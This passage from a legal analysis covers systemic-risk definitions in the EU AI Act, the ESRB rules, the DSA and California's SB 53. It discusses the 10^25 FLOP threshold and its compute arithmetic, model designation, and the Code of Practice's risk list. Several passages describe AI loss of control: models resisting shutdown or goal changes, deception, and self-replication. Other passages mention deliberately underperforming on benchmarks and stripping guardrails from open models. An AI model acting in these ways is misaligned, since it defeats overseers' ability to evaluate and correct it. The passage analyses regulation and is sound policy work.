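|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB Regulation | Disruption in the financial system | The financial system as a whole; the definition puts no duties on firms | Serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy | None |
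| Digital Services Act | Design, functioning or use of a service | Very large platforms and search engines | Four categories, from illegal content to public health | 45 million monthly users for coverage; none for harm |
| AI Act | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Providers of systemic-risk models | Significant market impact, due to the models' reach or to effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | 10^25 FLOP for a presumption of high-impact capabilities; none for harm |
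| California's SB 53 (New York's amended definition is similar) | Listed conduct by a frontier model | Developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property | 10^26 operations for coverage; more than 50 people or $1 billion for harm |

### A cyberattack that costs €2 billion

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in popular logistics software, then exploit it to shut down ports and warehouses across Europe for a week. Nobody dies, but the attack causes €2 billion (about $2.3 billion) in damage.

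The ESRB's definition depends more on where damage occurs than on how much there is. Harm to the real economy alone does not qualify, because the definition requires a disruption in the financial system. A week of closed ports would qualify only if it also endangered banks, insurers or payments. An attack on a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers in financial markets, could qualify more easily even if it did much less damage.

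The DSA probably doesn't apply either, since logistics software is not an online platform. It would be relevant if the criminals had spread their malicious code through advertisements on a very large social network, but the duty to assess the risk would still fall on the network, not the model's provider.

The AI Act covers this kind of attack most easily. Closing ports affects the Union market even on the narrow economic reading, and the attack harms public security. The capability could also spread at scale if the provider sold the model to many customers. The main dispute would be whether the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could argue that it wasn't if older models could have found the same flaw just as quickly. The Act sets no monetary threshold, and it requires the provider to assess the risk before any attack happens.

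Under California law, the attack might not count even though the damage is more than twice the threshold. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. This condition would not be met if the criminals chose the target, checked the model's work and launched the attack themselves, but it probably would be if they gave an AI agent a general instruction and left it to work alone. A court would also have to decide whether lost business is "damage to, or loss of, property". Destroyed equipment clearly is, but much of the cost of a closed port comes from late deliveries and missed sales. New York's original bill referred to damage to rights in money or property, which would have covered such losses more easily.

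### One model or many

Hacker and colleagues have a more basic objection to the AI Act. They argue that tying systemic risk to the advanced capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in finance and other fields, which looks for such risk in the interaction between parts. They distinguish four levels at which AI can cause it:

1. **Single model:** Many companies build on the same model, so one fault affects all of them at once.
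2. **Several models:** Models trained on similar data fail in the same way or at the same time, for example by making the same trades in a nervous market.
3. **Model and platform:** A platform amplifies what a model produces, as X did with Grok's images.
4. **Model and institution:** A public body or bank builds a model into its decisions. For example, predictive policing can send officers back to the districts where they made most arrests in the past, which entrenches any bias in the old records.

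The AI Act deals best with a single, widely used model, because its definition refers to reach and to spread along the value chain. The model must also be advanced, though Hacker and colleagues point out that a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure could do more damage than a huge one that few organisations rely on.

Failures involving several models are harder to fit into the Act. For example, ten banks might run their trading software on ten different mid-sized models, all trained on much the same financial data. If bad news led all ten models to recommend selling, the market could collapse. Tests of each model on its own might find nothing wrong, since selling on bad news is often sensible. None of the models would need to be near the frontier, so their providers might have no duty to assess systemic risk.

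One reply is that the AI Act regulates providers because they can act first. A provider can test a model before anyone else has access to it, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and delay or cancel its release. A company that only rents access can do few of these things, and a member of the public can do none. The reply is particularly strong for weapons, where one determined group with one model may be enough to cause harm and no network of institutions is needed. Once the model's files are public, the provider can't recall them.

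Financial regulation also tries to protect the whole system by putting duties on individual firms. Supervisors require the most important banks to hold extra capital, even though much of the danger lies in their links to others. So the AI Act's focus on providers does not in itself make it a poor law on systemic risk. Even Hacker and colleagues accept limiting the duties to certain models, provided the definition stays wider.

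The reply works less well for the ten banks. The provider of one model usually doesn't know which models the other nine banks use or how those models will react, so it can't prevent the collapse by testing its own model. Financial supervisors can ask all ten banks about their models. The ESRB's definition already covers the danger, because it applies to any disruption in the financial system, whether it starts with a bad loan or with software.

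## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act automatically classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate individual models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The automatic route needs no decision by any authority. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the provider has the extra duties as soon as the model meets the condition.

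### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the AI Act refers to evaluating a model's capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission is supposed to specify these in delegated acts. It had not done so when it issued the Guidelines in July 2025, so the only numerical test was the presumption in Article 51(2), which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

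Training computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, and *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Its advantage is that a company can work it out before training the model. Companies also rarely exceed the threshold by accident, because training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to a 2024 estimate by the European Commission.

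Under Article 51, a model below the threshold can still be classified as posing systemic risk. Suppose a company trains an unusually efficient model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matches the best in the world. Read literally, the Act classifies this model as posing systemic risk immediately and requires the company to notify the European Commission. But the Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or comply with the extra duties unless it has designated their model. This policy is sensible while no official benchmark exists, because such a provider has no agreed way of knowing that its model has reached the frontier, but it is only a policy and the Commission could change it.

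### What counts as training computation

For this threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Training that directly changes the model's parameters, from the first large run to later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model |
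| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or uses as a starting point | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
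| | Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it |

Providers may choose how to make the estimate. One method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The other starts from the model's design. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the Guidelines give a short formula:

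training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. In one example of the other method, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 23 days and finish the training run after about 84.

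Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design rather than a dense one, so they activate only some of their parameters for each token. The Guidelines don't give a short formula for these models, but their general method counts the operations actually performed, so only the active parameters count. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, however many parameters it has in total.

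Such a model can still exceed the threshold. Suppose the provider has a 400-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions. Writing text takes only the first two of the six operations, so this adds about 4 × 10^24 operations. Further training after the main run adds another 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Discarding nine-tenths of the practice problems would not lower the total, because the discarded samples count too.

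If the provider had published all 5 trillion tokens, though, it could leave out the compute used to generate them, and its total for the same model would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission allows this because it may be impossible to tell published synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for a company that finds the data online, but much less for the company that generated it.

The Guidelines also allow an error margin of 30%. A provider that estimates 1.06 × 10^25 operations may have used anything between about 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^25, so an estimate near the threshold can't reliably establish which side a model is on. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so using faster, less precise arithmetic doesn't reduce the total.

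The exception for distillation may matter more over time. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers can acquire some of its abilities. The computation used to generate private answers counts towards the threshold, but the far larger amount used to train the frontier model doesn't. The threshold also excludes computation at the time of use, which "reasoning" models use more of to improve their answers. Hacker and colleagues note that advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in efficiency had called the threshold into question before the EU had fully implemented it.

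### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the requirement or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, so under the Guidelines they should estimate the computation before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If the company with the 84-day run made its estimate the day before starting, it would have to notify the Commission about ten days before the model passed 10^25.

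The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's computation for the rest of the model's life. The company with the 40-billion-parameter model might not have to notify the Commission during the main training run, but might have to when it plans to generate synthetic data and train the model further.

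The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a product with a new name may legally be the same model as its predecessor. The Commission says it chose this rule for legal certainty, and admits that a good boundary between one model and the next is hard to define while the technology is changing so fast.

The Commission accepts that, under this rule, the grace period for older models, which lasts until 2 August 2027, may cover a version released today. A provider could therefore release much more capable versions of an old model before the duties begin. Outsiders may be unable to tell when this is happening, because it depends on unpublished training details.

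If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition.

### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite the computation used to train it, perhaps because training went badly or the company used inefficient methods.

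Companies can forecast an unfinished model's benchmark results by training smaller models and extrapolating. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the computation exceeds the threshold. A mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations is therefore more likely to avoid classification than an equally mediocre one trained with 5 × 10^25.

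A provider cannot use safety measures to argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. According to the Guidelines, a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the provider should present the safeguards as part of its risk mitigation.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

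Timing is the main difficulty for providers. They have to send their arguments with a notice that may be due before training begins, when even a good forecast is uncertain. The European Commission has eased this by saying that it may consider information submitted later. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a company whose model is clearly behind the frontier could spend months on evaluations and paperwork while it waits.

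### Whether capability alone is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as a systemic-risk model even if it poses no systemic risk. Article 51 suggests that it is, because a model "shall be classified" that way if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them.

Hacker and colleagues concede that, at first glance, the wording makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification, but they reject this literal reading. They think such capabilities are necessary, but that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, every frontier model would be classified as posing systemic risk, even one that could do no harm because its guardrails were nearly perfect.

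Article 52(2) is the best evidence for the view that a model must actually pose systemic risk to be classified as a systemic-risk model. It allows a provider to show that a model poses no systemic risks "and therefore should not be classified" that way, which would make little sense if capability alone determined classification. The name of the class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", also suggests that the risk has to exist.

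By contrast, under Recital 111 in the text published by the European Commission, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities", because such risks "result from particularly high capabilities". On this reading, nobody has to establish the risk separately.

The recital then adds "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The phrase is left over from the draft of November 2023, and under the final Article 51 a model's impact counts only if the Commission decides to designate the model. The "or" still creates a problem for Hacker and colleagues, because if every model in the class had to pose a systemic risk as defined, the Commission's power to designate models for their impact would have almost no use. The Commission clearly thinks the power has a use, since its *Learn more about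 the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the class as the "most advanced or most impactful" models.

On the most convincing reading of Articles 51 and 52 together, high-impact capabilities put a model in the class, and the provider can take it out by proving that it poses no systemic risk. Article 52(3) supports this reading because it requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they don't demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider, and the Commission never has to prove that the risk exists. This gives Hacker and colleagues part of what they want, because a harmless frontier model can leave the class, but the provider has to comply until it proves its case.

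Near-perfect guardrails would not take a model out of the systemic-risk class under the Guidelines, and rightly so. Users may find ways around the guardrails, and anyone who steals the model can try to remove them. If good guardrails did take a model out of the class, its provider would also no longer have a legal duty to maintain them.

It is hard to think of a model that matches the best in the world and poses no systemic risk even without safeguards. Its provider would have to show that someone with unrestricted access couldn't use it to cause large-scale harm, and will almost never be able to show this for a model that can write excellent software or explain difficult biology. Most disputes will therefore probably be about whether a model is at the frontier.

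### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. Annex XIII, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists seven criteria, from the number of parameters to the number of registered end users. The Commission must take all of them into account, and recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment".

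Under one of the seven criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption has a much smaller effect than the one at 10^25 FLOP, which puts a model in the class unless its provider proves otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one criterion and does not put a model in the class unless the Commission decides to act.

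The figure of 10,000 is also easier to reach than it looks, because the annex refers to businesses to which the model "has been made available", and these businesses need not use it. If a large cloud company offers a model to all its customers, the model could pass 10,000 on the first day, before any of them has tried it. But a model that people can download freely may have no registered users, even if thousands of companies run it on their own computers. The number of registered users is therefore a poor measure of reach for open models, which providers can't recall if something goes wrong. The Commission could respond by giving more weight to the other criteria or by amending the annex.

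For AI agents, the European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is classified as posing systemic risk. A model trained with fairly little computation could therefore qualify if it can work for days on its own with access to the internet.

Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider whose model was classified automatically has no equivalent right, although it may have a greater need for one, because the most advanced models keep improving after its own is classified.

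Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. No reliable reports seem to exist of a designation or of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption. Providers may still have tried, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on their arguments. Without the list, a company that builds on a model may have to rely on the provider to say whether the extra duties apply.

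### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt existing models, and the Act does not specify when one of them becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers a company to be the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold of a third of the original's training computation is only a rule of thumb for this test. If the original is classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

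For the dense model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. Very few companies could afford such a modification, and the Commission admits that the rule mainly concerns the future. If the modifying company can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original took, it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, the original provider's secrecy would lower the limit by almost three-quarters.

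The Commission prefers a fraction to a fixed amount because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Under a fixed amount, a company modifying a large model would be more likely to count as a provider than one making the same change to a small model. But the rule can leave a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. Neither company would have to notify the Commission, because company A never crossed the threshold and company B, having used less than a third of the original computation, normally isn't a provider.

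Computation is an even worse guide to some dangerous changes. Retraining an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, yet recital 110 lists the removal of guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. The one-third rule of thumb would miss such a change, but the Commission calls that figure only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether there is a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a company that strips the safeguards from a frontier model as a provider, though the Guidelines give such companies little warning of this.

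### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The European Commission interprets "most advanced" as a level of capability that can change over time, but the threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As companies build larger data centres, more and more models exceed the threshold despite being far less capable than the best. Better training methods also let some companies match last year's best models with less computation, so models that the threshold should cover can fall below it.

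The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter worried mostly that the threshold would cover too many models. In their statement on the European Commission's chapter, they accepted that 10^25 might have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. Their two figures, 5 to 15 providers and hundreds of models within a few years, measure different things, because one provider can have many models. The Commission also counts versions from the same pre-training run as one model, which reduces the number of models. Even so, hundreds of models would probably mean many more than 15 providers.

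No official count exists of the models now above the threshold. In late 2024 the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models and that this might change. In 2025 the chairs gave as examples OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so those three would probably no longer count as "most advanced" today.

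Hacker and colleagues worry that older models will lose their classification when better ones appear. The definition supports this worry, but the procedure makes the loss less likely. The presumption depends on training computation, which doesn't shrink, and the Commission compares a model's capabilities with those of other models at the time of notification. A model that was at the frontier then will probably stay in the class until its provider persuades the Commission to remove it. This is reassuring if an old model is still dangerous and widely used, but wasteful if the provider has to keep evaluating a model that has fallen far behind.

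Besides limiting enforcement to risks specific to the frontier, the chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, create a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, or explore thresholds based on capabilities. Raising the threshold is the simplest option, but if it went up to 10^26 FLOP, the model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below it even if it were the best in the world. The Commission would then have to designate that model individually. A faster way to contest the presumption would avoid this problem. It would exempt mediocre models while keeping efficient ones classified as posing systemic risk, but the AI Office would need enough expert staff to judge each case.

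A threshold based on capabilities would track the most advanced models more closely. The Commission asked the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house research service, for help with this. According to the JRC's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), a pool of experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on practical ways to decide which models are general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks. They produced six reports, including one on computation thresholds, and their work informed the Guidelines. The proposals include the combined benchmark scores and the count of direct users discussed earlier.

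The Commission could update a comparison based on benchmark scores whenever a better model appeared. But a provider can't be certain of a model's scores before training it, whereas it can calculate the training computation in advance. Companies might also make a model perform badly on the tests to keep it out of the class. It is probably best to keep computation as the trigger for notification and use benchmarks to decide which notified models stay in the class. The Guidelines already come close to this, though they don't specify how low a score must be for a model to leave the class.

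Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In spring 2026, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had not changed by spring 2026 either, when their web page offered only the original version.

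### ESM3 and the problem of "generality"

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so raising or lowering the threshold would not affect a model that isn't general-purpose. ESM3, the protein-design model discussed earlier, is the best-studied example. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and it predicts the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, but the larger two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

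*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. The researchers based these judgements on the model's documentation and did no experiments to check them. They acknowledge that other experts doubt whether today's biological tools add much to the real danger. The evidence is enough to justify a proper risk assessment, but it doesn't show that ESM3 would make an attack likely to succeed.

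The paper concludes that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, although the researchers think it should. The obstacle is the requirement of "significant generality". ESM3 can do several things with proteins, such as predicting structures and designing new sequences, but the Act doesn't specify whether variety within one scientific field is enough.

Recital 98 supports including ESM3. Under it, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data). ESM3 fits this description. But a large weather model might fit it too, and the Guidelines list a model built only for weather as an example of a model that is not general-purpose. ESM3 also fails the Guidelines' rule of thumb on types of output, unless "language" includes amino acid sequences, which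 is a strained reading.

The paper states that the smallest ESM3 easily exceeds the rule of thumb's other threshold, 10^23 FLOP, because its training used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. This doesn't fit the paper's other figures. By the standard formula, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens would use about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and reaching the stated amount would take about 165 passes through the data. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model, which the paper is mainly about, fails both the computation test and the language test.

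The Commission could still classify ESM3 as general-purpose without rewriting the Guidelines, which make an exception for models that miss both criteria but can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It could then designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII, which mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input or output. The annex also refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality", meaning each type of data, which supports comparing a protein model with the best protein models rather than with chatbots. But the annex's criteria apply only to models already considered general-purpose, so they can't establish that ESM3 is one.

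A provider could reasonably object that a model that designs proteins in five ways still does only one kind of task. If those five ways count as a wide range of tasks, forecasting rain, wind and temperature arguably should too, and general models become harder to distinguish from specialised ones. The researchers' preferred solution, designation together with revised Guidelines, would need a test that separates the protein model from the weather model. They suggest a test for generality within a specialised field, but they don't work out how it would treat the weather model.

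Their more thorough proposal is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that met the Annex XIII criteria, even if it wasn't general-purpose. This would fit the danger better, because a protein model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on whether it can also do unrelated tasks. The amendment would need new legislation from the Parliament and the Council. The researchers also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, but they point out that these controls would do little about an attacker already inside the EU.

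## The Code of Practice's list of risks and how it changed between drafts

Article 55 requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", but the Act doesn't list these risks. Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a method for signatories to identify them, and Appendix 1 lists four that signatories must always assess. The first two drafts of the list also included large-scale discrimination, and its removal caused a political fight in the spring of 2025.

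### How a signatory searches for systemic risks

Under the Code of Practice published by the European Commission, a provider first lists the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It considers five types of risk, which match the five interests in Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider what it knows about similar models, reports of serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

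The provider then analyses the nature of each candidate. The three essential characteristics repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) on capabilities, market impact and spread. The six contributing characteristics are:

- The risk increases with capabilities, or may emerge only at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
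- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight these six characteristics or require a minimum number of them. In theory a risk could have none of them and still be systemic, but a risk specific to the most advanced models will nearly always have the first.

The provider also looks at where the risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities and thirteen other sources. Capabilities are things the model can do, such as work autonomously for long periods, and propensities are things it tends to do, such as invent facts or favour one group of people over another. The other sources are mostly circumstances, such as which tools the model can use, how many people use it and how easily someone could steal it.

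Consider the risk that people might become emotionally dependent on a provider's model. It belongs on the first list because public mental health is one of the examples. If millions of people use the model, its reach could meet the market-impact condition, and the problem could spread through companion apps that other companies build on it. The condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to judge. The provider could remove the risk from the list if people became just as attached to much older chatbots, but should keep it, at least on the level reading of "specific", if the new model's voice and memory made the attachment markedly stronger.

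The provider must develop scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, describing how the harm could come about. The March 2025 draft required at least one scenario per risk, whereas the final text requires an "appropriate" number.

The four specified risks do not have to pass the test. Signatories must identify them for every systemic-risk model, even one that seems unable to pose them, although the analysis can then be short. If freely downloadable models caught up and one of these risks was no longer specific to the frontier, it would fall outside the Act's definition, but signatories would still have to assess it until the Code changed.

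### The definitions of the four specified risks

The definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers "attacks or accidents" that a model enables. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which would mostly help amateurs attempt an attack, and significantly increasing the impact an attacker could achieve, which would also help people who already have the skills. For example, a model could help a trained virologist make a pathogen more contagious. The definition covers help at any stage from design to use, and with materials as well as finished weapons.

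The Code sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". If 5% of untrained volunteers could complete a laboratory task with only the internet, few people would call an increase to 6% with a model's help significant, while nearly everyone would say so of an increase to 40%. The provider has to judge results in between. The March 2025 draft applied the word only to lowering barriers, so any increase in an attacker's potential impact would have counted. The final text applies it to both, which narrows the definition slightly. However, under the Code's glossary, the items listed after "including" are a minimum, so other kinds of help may also count.

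The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these three abilities is enough. The word "reliably" sets a high standard, because nobody could rely on a model that ignored even one stop command in a thousand. The possible causes listed in the Code include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

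The Code's definition of loss of control is more concrete than much of what researchers have written, because it names three abilities that a provider can test. Müller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is and what is being lost. They base their own definition on setting and achieving goals. The Code doesn't specify which humans must have the three abilities, though. When a company releases a model for download, it can no longer shut down other people's copies, but the people running those copies can. The definition refers to "humans" in general, so the better reading is that control is lost only when nobody has it. On that reading, a thief who runs a stolen model and keeps it under control creates a risk of misuse rather than loss of control.

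*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Pistillo, 2025), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, groups the Code with California's SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, as frameworks that would make developers assess and mitigate loss of control. The report also analyses degrees of loss of control, which fits the word "reliably" better than treating control as something humans either have or lack.

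Cyber offence covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also includes significantly lowering the barriers to offensive cyber operations, or significantly increasing their potential impact, and gives "attack scaling" as an example of how a model might do this. A provider therefore shouldn't ignore crude attacks, such as simple phishing emails, if its model lets one person run thousands of them at once, even though "large-scale sophisticated", read strictly, covers only attacks that are both large and sophisticated.

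Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". It can target a large part of the population or a few people who take especially important decisions, and its means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. "Strategic" suggests that a person or the model itself planned the distortion. A chatbot that flatters its users into bad decisions without anyone intending it would probably fall outside the definition. So would an ordinary romance scam with one victim, unless the victim had unusual power, as a central banker does. Using a model to run the same scam on a million people could qualify.

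The March 2025 definition of manipulation required that a person take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that this caused or was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final version also covers changes in belief that lead to no particular decision, and it drops the explicit requirement of harm. But the March text set a very low threshold for finding that the risk existed. Under its guidance, the risk existed unless the provider could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that the model would enable an AI system to use manipulative techniques of the kind the Act bans. Hardly any provider of a fluent language model could have ruled that out, and the final text has no such test.

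### Four versions in eight months

The AI Office selected independent experts, who chaired the working groups and drafted the Code. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first two drafts to 14 November and 19 December 2024. The chairs received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. A third draft followed in March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

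In the table, a "mandatory" risk is one that every signatory had to treat as systemic, a "candidate" risk is one that signatories had to consider when looking for further systemic risks, and an "optional" risk is one that they could consider where appropriate.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
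| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, together with disinformation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | A possible cause of loss of control |
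| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Candidate |
| Loss of privacy | Optional | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Left as an open question | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
| Environmental damage | Optional | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
| Dependence on a few models | Not named | Candidate | Not named | Not named |
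| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Candidate |

The first draft asked readers how to decide whether a risk is systemic. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used three practical criteria, in addition to the Act's definition and features such as speed and irreversibility. Major international frameworks had to recognise the risk, model providers had to be able to assess it, and earlier work had to have shown that at least part of it could be assessed. These criteria favoured risks that researchers had already studied, so a new risk that nobody yet knew how to measure would have had trouble getting onto the list, however serious it was. The chairs removed the criteria from the next draft because they might change or depend on the individual company.

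The November 2024 draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk, because models that do AI research could greatly accelerate development and lead to unpredictable new models. From December, the drafts treated it as part of the risk of humans losing oversight or control. The final text lists a model that creates or improves AI autonomously as one possible cause of loss of control, and includes the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk.

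That definition would barely apply if a model made a company's researchers ten times as productive while they still chose every experiment and could stop the model at any time, because nobody would have lost control of it. But the company might then produce new models faster than its own safety staff, or the AI Office, could examine them. The first draft would have required every signatory to treat that as a systemic risk. Now a provider has to find it through the general search, probably as a risk to society as a whole.

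The second draft renamed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight", and the third, published in March 2025, restored the old name because commenters found it clearer. The third draft defined the risk as an inability to oversee and control autonomous models that might result in large-scale threats to safety or security, or in other systemic risks. The more important change came in the final Code, which no longer limits the definition to autonomous models or specifies a resulting harm. Signatories must therefore examine a model's resistance to shutdown even if they can't yet describe how it would hurt anyone. They still consider harm later, when they estimate the probability and severity of the risk.

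The November 2024 draft listed disinformation as part of the manipulation risk, alongside loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The December draft removed these and shifted the focus to coordinated campaigns. The final text still includes "false content" among its examples of possible risks, but no specified risk covers a model that makes its users slightly worse informed without anyone planning it.

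### Why the drafters removed discrimination

The drafters had already narrowed the discrimination risk once. The first draft covered large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. In December they limited the risk to discrimination that results from the model's propensities, for example when many employers use one biased model to make important decisions. They excluded intentional misuse, such as a landlord instructing a model to reject foreign applicants.

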